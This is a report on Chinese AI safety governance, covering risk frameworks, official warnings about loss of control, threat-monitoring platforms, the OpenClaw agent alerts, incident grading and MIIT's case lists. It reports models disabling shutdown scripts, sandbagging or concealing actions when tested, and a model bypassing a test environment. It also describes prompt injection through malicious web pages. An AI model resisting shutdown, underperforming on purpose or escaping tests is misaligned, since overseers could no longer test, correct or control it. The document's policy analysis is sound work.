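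The 2026 edition has a separate section on cyberattacks. It describes attackers who need only ordinary language to direct a complex operation, and who might build and spread autonomous cyberweapons. It predicts that defences based on fixed rules and known malware samples will fail, because an AI system can change its methods during an attack. It adds that an autonomous attack could cause a large incident without warning.

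The official treatment of biology is less clear. According to Geopolitechs, the 2024 and 2025 editions both list access to knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk. Sheehan and Singer also found a separate concern in the 2025 edition that easier access to biological information would create new research ethics problems.

The two concerns need different precautions. An ethics committee may stop a reckless university scientist, but not a terrorist, who would not seek its approval. Limiting what a model will explain about dangerous organisms could hinder both, but also some legitimate research.

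At a press conference on 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five groups of risk: technical weaknesses, the growing abilities of frontier models, agents, misuse, and "technological hegemony". Under misuse, she said that AI had made it easier to enter biology, genetics and other fields with high ethical risks, which could lead to breaches of research ethics, according to Taiyuan News' *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026).

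Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, headlined its issue on the subject with the regulator's warnings about loss of control and biology. The headline is accurate, but Wang did not mention biological weapons in that passage. Her words show that the CAC recognises a problem with access to biology, but they are weaker evidence that it has a plan for models that could help someone cause an epidemic.

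The central government has been more direct about chemistry. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the State Council's information office called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both peaceful and military uses, "increasingly prominent". The newsletter AI Safety in China noted that the paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues did not mention dangers from AI. It suggested that the office may simply have wanted to highlight a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had helped to host.

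### What officials mean by loss of control

Chinese writers had no settled definition of "loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控) for AI when researchers at Tsinghua University surveyed the term in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). The researchers distinguished a machine that stops following rules or human wishes from the much more serious case in which people lose the ability to manage it. A faulty robot can be out of control in the first sense while its owner can still cut the power.

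In 2024 TC260's drafters mainly had the second sense in mind. The Straits Times reported that they could not rule out a future AI obtaining resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power. In 2025 they added that AI might make a large, sudden and unexpected leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website linked their new principle of preventing loss of control to threats to human survival.

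By 2026 the drafters could also describe behaviour that researchers and companies had reported. Some models had changed or disabled a shutdown script and carried on with a task. Others had recognised a test and deliberately done worse or concealed what they had done. The drafters treat these behaviours as inherent risks and warn that they cast doubt on safety tests, because a model that hides its abilities may look safer than it is.

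They still class the possible loss of human control as a derived risk, but they no longer present it as entirely remote. In the preface they write that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself and accelerating its own development. They call for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of that development will exceed what people can predict or control.

This mixture makes official statements easy to misread. Wang based her warning of "extreme" loss of control on the recent break-outs from safety tests. Companies and regulators can reduce the danger of such break-outs now with stronger isolation, narrower permissions and better monitoring. These measures would not settle how to handle a system that could outwit the people monitoring it.

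Wang's fifth risk was misleading test reports, which she accused unnamed countries of producing to discredit other countries' models, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. Some foreign tests may be poor or politically motivated. But in August 2026 researchers reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. A regulator that dismissed such findings because of where they came from could miss the behaviour Wang described.

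### How seriously leaders take the danger

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping asked governments to take inherent and secondary risks seriously and to build systems of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always remained under human control, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry's summary omits his most explicit words. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes him as calling for constant refinement of "measures to forestall loss of control".

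Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies considers this Xi's first known reference to loss of control specifically in connection with AI. In January he had used the term for future technologies in general. Arcesati wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech that Chinese leaders have long demanded "controllable" technology, but that the word can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic products.

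Arcesati was not convinced that Xi shared many AI safety researchers' concern about alignment, the problem of making a system pursue the goals that people intend. Xi's reference to inherent risks may suggest that he did, because such risks include flaws in a model's design. An essay published in the Party's leading theory journal the day before the speech pointed to a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgement and power as they come to rely on AI.

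Writing in the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group put more weight on where safety appeared in the speech. She wrote that leaders used to mention it briefly near the end, but Xi gave it a prominent place. She linked the change to the progress of Chinese models. While they were far behind, officials could treat the most severe dangers as distant and concentrate on regulating applications. Now that the models are close to the frontier, China also has more to gain abroad from appearing responsible. Lu left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic and whether action would follow.

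Other senior officials have used similar language. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang warned that humanity could lose control of AI if governments were slow to regulate it, according to *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported that in September Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control". These similar statements suggest that Xi's wording was probably deliberate, although Li and Guo were both calling for international governance, which is easy to do.

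TC260 also adopted Xi's language quickly, which shows that a leader's speech can shape technical advice within weeks. Less than two months after the speech, TC260's drafters wrote that they were seeking answers to his four questions about AI, and they repeated his list of laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency response almost word for word. They also call promoting innovation the "first task", which suggests that they do not expect safety to slow development much.

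The strongest evidence that loss of control is a lower priority is CAICT's November 2025 proposal to rank dangers by how severe and likely the harm is and how mature the technology is. AI Safety in China explains that problems that are severe, likely and already present come first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority because they are likely but less severe. Loss of control linked to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities or more) is a medium-low priority because CAICT considers the possible harm very severe but unlikely soon, and the technology immature.

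This ranking is a reasonable way to allocate inspectors who have to deal with leaks and fraud today. It works less well for a danger that may arrive suddenly, as TC260 had warned two months earlier, because regulators who wait until the technology is mature may have little time to prepare. CAICT partly met this objection by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation. CAICT also made its ranking before the incidents of July 2026, which have made it look much more likely that agents will break out of tests. Those incidents are less direct evidence about whether a general intelligence would take control from humans.

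Political control also remains a high priority. Lianhe Zaobao reported that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed threats to political security first among six risks in his September article. This fits the emphasis on information control that Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts close to the regulators described. His evidence is second-hand, but it concerns the regulators' daily work, which is hard to learn about from speeches.

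A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that officials had moved AI safety much higher on the agenda but had not yet decided what they thought of it. The speaker was describing the period before Anthropic's Mythos model, and statements since then show greater concern. The evidence suggests that Chinese leaders take loss of control seriously enough to plan for it, but there is much less evidence that they would delay an important model because of it.

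### Which duties have followed

Officials have moved closer to binding rules on agents than in any other area. According to The Standard, the joint policy of May 2026 also says that users should know about an agent's autonomous decisions and keep the final say over them. The planned mandatory standard could turn such general demands into requirements that an assessor can test.

TC260 had already done some of the technical work in a 90-page report on agents. Its researchers identified 11 security threats and concentrated on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. They also recommended limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. If the drafters of the mandatory standard follow the same priorities, the standard will probably do more to prevent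 misuse of permissions than to detect models that deceive their testers.

The 2026 framework sets out a way to supervise frontier models in general but does not yet require it. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described to state television three layers of checks, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. In the same report, CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China still lacked regular specialist testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards.

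Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies could publish. The controls that the Ministry of Commerce proposed in October were instead on exports. The proposed controls would cover models based partly on their size and rank, which are poor indicators of dangerous behaviour. Arcesati had already questioned whether discussion of such controls reflected concern about alignment or about losing valuable technology.

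The amended Cybersecurity Law added no new binding duties for AI developers, as AI Safety in China pointed out. The national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but officials had not published a draft of a comprehensive law, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants to address loss of control more directly by giving the State Council explicit power to suspend the development or deployment of AI that could threaten human survival, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Unlike the filing rules, this power would cover models before their release. Officials would still need a way to recognise a dangerous model in time, and Zhou acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

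## Threat-awareness platforms and how warnings are issued

Chinese agencies issue most of their warnings about AI through systems they built for ordinary cybersecurity. A threat-awareness platform (态势感知, *taishi ganzhi*) collects signals about vulnerabilities and attacks, combines them to identify current threats, and issues warnings. In early 2026, several agencies that run such systems warned about OpenClaw, an open-source agent created by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. OpenClaw connects a language model to a user's files, accounts and messaging apps, and lets the model run commands on the computer by itself. Chinese users call it "the lobster", after its logo.

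### From an exposed port to a warning

The work starts with finding systems that outsiders can reach. A scanner tries internet addresses and records which ones answer on the port a particular program uses, usually 18789 for OpenClaw. According to Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, older versions of OpenClaw accepted connections from any network, not just from the user's own machine. This made them easy for a scanner to find.

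The platform also collects logs, which record who connected to a system and which commands ran on it. Software makers and researchers add reports of flaws that a scan alone would miss.

Analysts then match their findings to known flaws and attacks. In March 2026, for example, the Western Australian government's security centre (WASOC) warned that malicious websites could take over an OpenClaw agent without any action by its user. *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (WASOC, 2026) lists every version before 2026.1.29 as affected. A platform that finds an older version can warn the owner before anyone attacks. Attackers can use the same method. A Chinese alert for industrial companies, published by Huanqiu, pointed out that they could scan for exposed control pages and, with little effort, match them to more than 80 known OpenClaw flaws.

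Matching works less well against prompt injection because an attacker can word the hidden instructions in many ways, and the agent that obeys them uses permissions its owner granted. The log may show only an authorised program deleting files. The platform therefore also has to look for unusual behaviour, such as an agent suddenly sending passwords to an unfamiliar address.

After matching, the platform scores each case and decides whether to warn the operator or the public. The response is usually up to the operator. For example, *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, a checklist from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, has users run a command to see whether port 18789 is open to the network. If it is, they restrict it to their own machine, set an access token of at least 32 random characters and replace any keys an intruder could have read.

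A count of exposed systems measures opportunities for attack, since an exposed installation has not necessarily been hacked. Scanners also miss anything not connected to the public internet, so if a model inside a developer's laboratory were trying to leave its test environment, the developer would have to detect that itself.

### Choosing when to raise the alarm

A simple score shows why warnings involve a trade-off. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a platform rates each server from 0 to 1 on its exposure to the internet (*E*), its match to known flaws and attacks (*K*) and its unusual behaviour (*B*), and then calculates

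*S* = 0.4*E* + 0.35*K* + 0.25*B*

An OpenClaw server with no login and an outdated version might have *E* = 1, *K* = 0.8 and *B* = 0.2, giving a score of 0.40 + 0.28 + 0.05 = 0.73. Another server is well hidden and fully updated, but its agent has read a malicious web page and begun copying files. With *E* = 0.2, *K* = 0.1 and *B* = 0.9, it scores only 0.34, even though it is the one under attack. The formula gives more weight to *E* and *K*, which cover familiar problems, than to *B*.

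The platform could catch the second server by lowering the score at which it raises an alert. Suppose it watches 10,000 servers and attackers are inside 100 of them:

| Alert threshold | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 55% |
| 0.6 | 85 | 15 | 400 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 97 | 3 | 2,500 | 4% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3 catches 12 more attacks but adds 2,100 false alarms. Staff who must check 25 or more alerts to find one real attack may start to ignore the alerts. A hospital might accept the extra false alarms for machines that keep patients alive, but not for its office printers.

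Published claims about these systems often give the share of attacks blocked without the false-alarm rate, although a system could block every attack by blocking all traffic. *AI大模型技术背景下网络数据安全协同防护体系构建* (Song Chao and Wang Jingfen, 2026), an article in a Chinese industry magazine, describes a platform that combines weighted features of network traffic into a threat score from 0 to 1. It reports that the platform raised the interception rate for deepfake attacks from 71.3 to 96.8 per cent. The article attributes these figures to "public online data" and does not describe the test or give a false-alarm rate.

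### What counts as a threat-awareness platform

A vulnerability list is one of the sources a platform uses, but it does not meet the definition by itself. The China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD), for example, has an entry for the open Ollama port that describes the flaw and names the affected product. The entry shows that Ollama is dangerous in its default state, but not which companies are running it or whether anyone is attacking them.

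A company's security centre usually meets the definition. Its staff collect logs from the company's machines, compare them with known attacks and alert the people who can respond. But they see only their own company's network, so they could miss a campaign that attacks fifty companies once each. National platforms are useful mainly because they can combine evidence from many companies.

A content-monitoring system that looks for political rumours or pornography does not meet the definition, because it monitors what people and models say rather than vulnerabilities and attacks. The boundary is less clear when an attack causes the forbidden output, for example when someone has poisoned a model's training data. Concordia AI's risk-monitoring platform also falls outside the definition, because it tracks how models perform in tests.

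A public warning does not prove that a threat-awareness platform detected the problem. In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security warned on WeChat about relay services, which give Chinese developers access to American models such as Claude and GPT. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* reported that some of these services stored users' data without proper encryption, secretly substituted cheaper models or contained backdoors. The ministry may have learned this from continuous monitoring, investigations or complaints. Its notice gives useful advice, but outsiders cannot tell how well the ministry would spot the next problem.

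### The public platforms that handle AI threats

Several national bodies collect and publish information about threats to AI systems, each under a different authority.

| Platform | Who runs it | Main work | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNCERT, with its database CNVD | National emergency response team, under the CAC | Issues alerts, coordinates responses and lists flaws | Ollama in 2025, OpenClaw in 2026 |
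| NVDB, the threat and vulnerability information sharing platform | MIIT | Receives flaw reports and issues alerts | OpenClaw, from February 2026 |
| National notification centre | Ministry of Public Security | Passes on threat information and issues alerts | Count of exposed OpenClaw systems |
| CNNVD, another national vulnerability database | China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center | Lists flaws | A flaw in how Ollama reads model files |

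Flaws in AI software appear in general vulnerability databases alongside flaws in routers and office programs. This works well when the fault is an ordinary programming error. CNNVD (2026) lists one in Ollama 0.12.10, which accepted the string length stated in a model file without checking it, so a malicious file could crash the service. The entry rates the flaw as medium severity and gives the affected version, so users know what to replace.

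A model's tendency to follow hidden instructions is harder to record in this way. It may affect many products built on the same model, vary with the wording of the attack and persist after an update. A database of such weaknesses would need to record how often an attack succeeds and under what conditions, because users could not tell from a version number alone whether they were safe.

### Who must report, and who sees the reports

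The main reporting duty comes from the Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, which the CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security issued in July 2021. Since 1 September 2021, companies that provide software or hardware in China have had to report vulnerabilities in their products to MIIT's platform within two days of learning of them. The platform passes each report to the police notification centre and CNCERT at the same time. The provisions encourage independent researchers to report what they find but do not require it.

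The rules also generally bar researchers from revealing a flaw before the maker has released a fix, and they bar researchers from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the maker. A Chinese researcher who finds a flaw in OpenClaw can therefore tell its developers abroad. Researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University have disclosed an OpenClaw vulnerability and published a patch for it, according to AI Safety in China.

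Security specialists in many countries keep flaws secret until a fix is ready, because publishing earlier would help attackers. The dispute is about the Chinese state receiving reports of flaws before then. Two days is rarely enough to write, test and distribute a fix, so officials will often know about a flaw that attackers could still use.

*Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that CNCERT shared vulnerability information with technical partners that included a regional bureau of the Ministry of State Security, which conducts cyber espionage. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* suggested that the rules had probably contributed to greater use of previously unknown flaws by hackers based in China. This evidence is circumstantial, because access to a report does not prove that an intelligence agency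 exploited it, and a rise in attacks may have other causes, such as more skilled hackers. But the rules contain no public safeguard against such use, so foreign companies have good reason to worry.

MIIT has shown that it expects to be told about vulnerabilities early. In November 2021, an Alibaba Cloud engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source logging tool, and reported it to the tool's American maintainers. MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud as a partner of its threat-information platform for six months because the company had not also reported the flaw promptly to the ministry.

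Under CAC measures in force since 1 November 2025, most network operators have four hours to report an attack or serious failure to the provincial cyberspace authority if it falls in the top three of four severity grades. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. These deadlines are short enough for officials to warn other potential victims while an attack is still under way.

Neither duty fits a dangerous discovery in an AI laboratory well. If a model deceived its testers but nobody broke into a network, the developer could argue that it had found neither a product vulnerability nor a cybersecurity incident. The disclosure duty planned for the AI law might close this gap, depending on how its drafters define a safety risk.

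### The OpenClaw warnings

The first official warning came on 5 February 2026, about three months after OpenClaw appeared. CGTN (2026) reported that MIIT's platform had found high risks in default or badly configured installations and advised organisations to check their public exposure, permissions and passwords. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were already renting customers servers to run the agent. That week the security firm Wiz reported a flaw in Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents, that had exposed the private data of thousands of people.

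By the end of February, researchers had disclosed at least 110 flaws in OpenClaw. Attack code for three of them was public, according to Xiamen University Tan Kah Kee College's *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示*.

On the evening of 10 March, CNCERT issued a broader alert. It called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile" (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*). According to *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral* (Global Times, 2026), the agent could misread an instruction and delete emails or production data, and malicious plugins could steal keys or make the computer part of a botnet (a group of hijacked machines).

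MIIT's platform followed on 11 March with "six dos and six don'ts", according to GMT8 Press. The platform drafted them with agent providers, security companies and operators of vulnerability-collection platforms. The full text, which Huanqiu republished, covers office work, software development, personal assistance and financial trading. The platform advises users to install the latest official version, grant only the permissions a task needs and keep detailed logs. It also advises them to reject any "skill pack" (an add-on that gives the agent new abilities) that asks them to download a ZIP file, run a script or enter a password.

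The advice on trading covers an everyday form of loss of control. The drafters warned that an agent without an emergency cut-off could run out of control (*shikong*) and place orders repeatedly. They recommended adding a cut-off and having a person confirm important operations. Both measures would also help against more capable agents, provided those agents could not disable the cut-off or mislead the person confirming their actions.

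Two more bodies had issued warnings by 13 March. The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center warned industrial companies that an agent with access to factory controls might ignore an operator's instructions, stop a production line or damage equipment (GMT8 Press, *Release Risk Warning Bulletin for Industrial Sector OpenClaw Applications*, 2026). The police notification centre provided the first official count. It found more than 200,000 active OpenClaw systems reachable over the internet worldwide, about 23,000 of them in China (Zhao, *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw*, 2026).

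About a week after CNCERT's alert, the Ministry of State Security published its "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which also warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. On 22 March, CNCERT and an industry association released separate advice for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). TC260 then drafted a practice guide covering installation through removal, and the AIIA began testing the cloud platforms.

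According to AI Safety in China, the manual's title drew more than 1 million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's alert more than 100,000 times. On 16 March, Thailand's emergency response team, ThaiCERT, passed CNCERT's warning on to its own users in *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026).

It is much less clear whether the warnings made people safer. Nobody published how many of the 23,000 Chinese installations their owners later secured. Other counts do not help, because they come from different dates and probably different methods. The Xiamen college cites a February count of more than 135,000 exposed systems worldwide, while Shanghai Jian Qiao University gives more than 340,000. Repeating the police scan a month later with the same method would have been more informative than either count.

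There is also little evidence of actual harm. OECD's *Widespread Security Incidents and Risks from OpenClaw AI Agent in China* (2026) mentions data leaks, hijacked systems and fraud, but it is an AI-generated summary. The Western Australian centre had received no reports of the flaw being used to attack state government networks.

MLex's *China's OpenClaw frenzy draws security warnings amid nationwide uptake* (2026) interpreted the alerts as an attempt to cool a rush that local governments had joined. The warnings could serve that purpose as well as improve security. Their technical advice was sound, and the agencies did not ban the agent. But cloud companies had offered one-click installation of OpenClaw before most of the warnings appeared, so many users probably installed it without knowing what it could access. Safer default settings on those platforms would have protected people who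 never read an alert.

The Ollama warning a year earlier was simpler. CNVD's *Ollama未授权访问漏洞* (2025) listed the missing login check on 1 March 2025 and recorded no detailed fix. On 13 March, *Ollama Unauthorized Access Vulnerability Due to Improper Configuration (CNVD-2025-04094)* (2025), from the security company NSFOCUS, reported that attackers were already exploiting the flaw. Later that month, Chinese media reported that nearly 90 per cent of servers running privately installed AI models lacked proper protection, according to OECD's *Risks of Unprotected AI Large Models*, another machine-written summary.

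In both cases the danger came largely from a program that accepted connections from anyone by default, and owners could greatly reduce the danger by closing a port. Intruders could steal a model or misuse computing power through Ollama, while through OpenClaw they could also use the user's files and accounts. A malicious web page could do the same through OpenClaw even if the port was closed, so network scanning is less effective against the risks of agents than it was against those of model servers.

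### Grading an incident

TC260's emergency-response guide for generative AI services, adopted on 15 September 2025 and released a week later, advises providers to prepare and practise emergency plans, monitor their services, contain incidents and learn from them. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that the guide's ten categories of incident come from an existing national cybersecurity standard.

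AI Safety in China groups these categories into harmful content, data security and cyberattacks. A company judges severity by the importance of the affected services and data, the business loss and the harm to society. It then assigns one of four levels:

- **Level 1, especially major.** An example is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security.
- **Level 2, major.** An example is a mass leak of sensitive personal data.
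- **Level 3, significant.**
- **Level 4, general.**

Incidents at Level 3 or above must be reported immediately, while Level 4 incidents follow a routine procedure, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*.

In March 2026, during the OpenClaw rush, a Chinese AI security firm included a private encryption key in the installation package of a product based on OpenClaw, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Security Firm Leaks SSL Private Key in OpenClaw-Based Product* (2026). Anyone who extracted the key could have used it to intercept and alter users' communications.

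The affected data were important because users give such an agent access to their accounts. If the firm replaced the key before anyone misused it, the business loss and social harm were probably small, so Level 4 would be reasonable. If attackers had read some customers' messages, Level 3 would fit better. A large theft of sensitive personal data would raise the grade to Level 2. The firm might not know which had happened when it had to choose a level, so it would be safer to report at Level 3 and lower the grade later.

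A near miss can easily be graded too low when two of the three measures depend on damage already done. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in rules from the European Union and California. The paper applied its own eight-criterion scheme to ten incidents. One incident, an exposed database on a platform for agents, had caused little harm but could have caused a great deal. The scheme flagged it only because it included a separate test for near misses.

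Gomez and colleagues also found that rules often overlook many small incidents with a common cause. For example, a leak from any one of the 23,000 exposed OpenClaw systems in China might be Level 4, but together such leaks could give an attacker access to thousands of organisations. European financial rules require firms to combine related incidents before grading them. Gomez and colleagues recommend that regulators also watch for abnormal changes in the rate of a continuing harm, because a single threshold would trigger either constantly or never. They did not test TC260's guide, but TC260 could adopt both ideas without changing the four levels.

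The guide contains little on extreme dangers. AI Safety in China found brief references to AI-assisted cyberattacks and none to loss of control. Analysts at Trivium China even headlined their summary *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025), though they acknowledged that the guide also covers attacks on AI services. The government's wider emergency planning is more ambitious. Zhang and colleagues note that the national plan of February 2025 lists AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need monitoring and prevention.

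They argue that China should also prepare before an emergency begins. Developers would decide which dangerous abilities to test for and what to do if a model crossed a set threshold. This would fill the guide's largest gap, because a company that has lost control of a highly capable model may have little time to assemble a response team and agree on a level.

MIIT is also among the contributors to a draft international guideline on managing incidents in generative AI services. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, was considering the draft, *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI* (2026), in August.

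### 360's tools and their claims

Security companies increasingly use AI to search for software flaws before attackers find them. At its ISC.AI conference on 24 June 2026, the Chinese company 360 presented two AI security tools. Tulongfeng looks for software vulnerabilities, and Yitianzhen automates defence and incident response. 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, called Tulongfeng the "Chinese Mythos", after an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws on a large scale.

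360 claimed that Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws and that the Chinese government had confirmed 105 of them, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"*, which drew on Reuters. TechRadar added that nobody could independently verify what the tools could do.

Even if both numbers are correct, they do not measure how good the tool is. The confirmed flaws are about 3 per cent of the total. The rest may be awaiting review, or they may include duplicates, harmless bugs and mistakes. The figures also leave out how severe the flaws were, how many an older scanner would have found and how much work human experts did. A fair comparison would give Tulongfeng, Mythos and a team of human specialists the same unfamiliar software and the same time, and then count their false reports as well as their discoveries. The industry coalition that 360 announced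 that month could organise such a test, but outsiders would have to run it for the result to count as independent evidence.

Zhou said that Chinese models were still 20 to 30 per cent behind in basic capability, but did not explain how he had measured the gap. The admission is more believable because it did not help his sales pitch. His solution was to combine several weaker components into what he compared to a professional team. This is plausible, since much of the work of finding flaws is running tests and checking results, but 360 published no evidence that it closes the gap.

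Such tools also make the dispute over the 2021 rules more important. Zhou described them as a weapon that could change "cyber offence and defence". If AI can find thousands of flaws faster than companies can repair them, whoever receives the reports first will have a growing number of flaws to exploit. The same reports could also let CNCERT and MIIT warn Chinese companies much earlier. Outsiders could judge which use prevailed if MIIT published how many reports it received, how quickly makers fixed the flaws and which agencies had seen them before the fix.

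## Representative cases and what official recognition shows

Chinese authorities publish representative cases (典型案例, *dianxing anli*) for companies and the public to learn from. Some describe a practice to copy and others a violation that officials punished, so readers cannot tell from the term alone whether the authority approved of what happened. A company can advertise its place on a list of favourable cases, and customers may then assume that its product is secure.

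### Practices to copy, violations and collections

A ministry that wants companies to copy a practice invites applications, asks experts to choose among them and publishes a list. In July 2026 MIIT named 285 representative cases of AI use for 2025. One, from the Hunan company Zhantong, is a system that checks photographs for workplace hazards.

Regulators and police publish violations to deter others. On 16 June 2026 the Ministry of Public Security's cyber bureau released ten cases of online rumours. Merits & Tree summarises one in which a business owner in Guangxi used AI to make fake interviews with uniformed police officers and posted them as advertisements. Two weeks earlier, police in Shanxi published five AI cases. Four involved invented disasters (a factory explosion, two road accidents and a stadium fire). In the fifth, someone sold goods in a live stream using an unauthorised AI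 double of the chair of the Kuomintang, Taiwan's main opposition party. On 12 February the CAC issued a batch of cases on missing AI labels, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*.

The facts in such a warning are usually more reliable than those in a success story, because officials have investigated them. Before punishing the author of the explosion video, for example, police established that the factory had had no accident. But the police cases are about people who posted content, so readers learn what not to post and very little about whether the AI tools had safeguards.

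Alliances, conferences and media organisations also compile collections of cases, often from material that companies supply. In December 2025 Xinhuanet, the website of the state news agency, published *实体经济和数字经济深度融合发展报告（2025）*, which it had prepared with a team from the China Software Testing Center. They had invited companies to submit AI products and solutions, and wanted to create models for whole industries to follow.

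Vendors also write about AI security. Twelve organisations, including the security vendors 360 and Qi An Xin, wrote China Unicom's white paper on AI security governance, *人工智能安全治理白皮书（2025）* (2025). Such vendors know the technology well, but they have a commercial interest in which solutions readers adopt.

### How MIIT chose its 285 cases

MIIT announced its call for cases on 15 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology closes consultation on list of selected*. AI was one of six fields in which the ministry was collecting cases, as Chongqing's economic commission told local companies. The others included advanced computing, telecommunications services and the industrial internet. Instructions issued by local governments show how a case could get onto the AI list.

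Any organisation with its own legal status in mainland China could apply, including companies, public institutions, associations, universities and research institutes. MIIT's application rules, which the city of Quanzhou passed on to its districts, required three years of sound finances and a clean credit record. Up to five organisations could apply together. The lead applicant could submit no more than five cases, each in a different category, and could not enter the same case again through a subsidiary.

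The system also had to be in use already and to have produced results. Applicants described it on an online platform, printed the form, stamped it and handed it to the local industry department. In the summary table that went with the recommendations, they had 300 Chinese characters to describe their work, its results and its special features. The rules required "objective and truthful" material, but not an independent test, the raw data behind the results or a record of failures.

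Local officials then decided which cases to recommend. Guangdong's Department of Industry and Information Technology (2025) told cities to check applications carefully. Online forms were due on 15 December and each city's recommendations on 18 December, so officials had only three days to check a form submitted on the last day.

Large state-owned companies under the central government could skip this local check and recommend their own cases directly to MIIT. Each of these companies, and each city that the central government plans for separately from its province, could submit up to 30 cases. Ten central companies could therefore have submitted 300 cases, more than MIIT chose. The ministry did not say in its final notice how many applications it received, so outsiders cannot tell how hard it was to get on the list.

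MIIT organised the expert review. The application rules do not specify who the experts were, how they scored the cases or whether they visited any of the sites. The ministry published the proposed list on 24 June 2026 and accepted objections until 1 July. An objection period can expose a copied project or a false claim of ownership, but it is less useful for checking performance because a competitor rarely knows how often someone else's system fails.

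The winners received publicity and official encouragement. The final notice, reproduced in Guizhou Radio and Television's *贵州入选！2025年人工智能应用典型案例名单公布* (2026), asks recipient organisations to give the cases more support, use them as models and speed up their large-scale adoption. It does not mention prize money, a certificate or any exemption from regulation.

### How many cases concern the security of AI

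MIIT invited cases in 27 categories, none of them devoted to AI security. Two categories mention it. The one for standards and protocols may cover safe use among other subjects, and the one for service providers may include services that protect AI systems. A company with a tool for testing models could also apply in the category for evaluation products. By contrast, MIIT gave a whole category to civil explosives and emergency safety, where AI might monitor a detonator factory or give early warning of a flood.

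Local media reports from Changsha, Guizhou and Shandong name eight of the 285 entries. Two concern *anquan*, in both cases the physical safety of workers, and none of the eight is mainly about protecting an AI system or controlling its behaviour. The other six include drug research, checks on tunnelling equipment and a Huawei cloud service for building models. Eight entries are too few to estimate the overall share of security cases, but they fit the priorities in the call.

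Zhantong's system is the best documented of the safety entries. *长沙6个案例入选工信部AI“国家队”* (Chen and Qing, 2026) reports that when a worker takes a photograph with a phone, the AI marks possible hazards within seconds, cites the basis for each finding and suggests a correction. The system can also analyse video from a company's existing cameras around the clock. An industrial park in Hunan connected more than 3,000 cameras at over 300 companies. In a year the system reported more than 5,000 hazards, 98 per cent of which were dealt with, and work accidents fell by nearly a third.

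The other safety entry comes from the Hunan Nonferrous Metals group, which uses AI video analysis to monitor safety in its mines.

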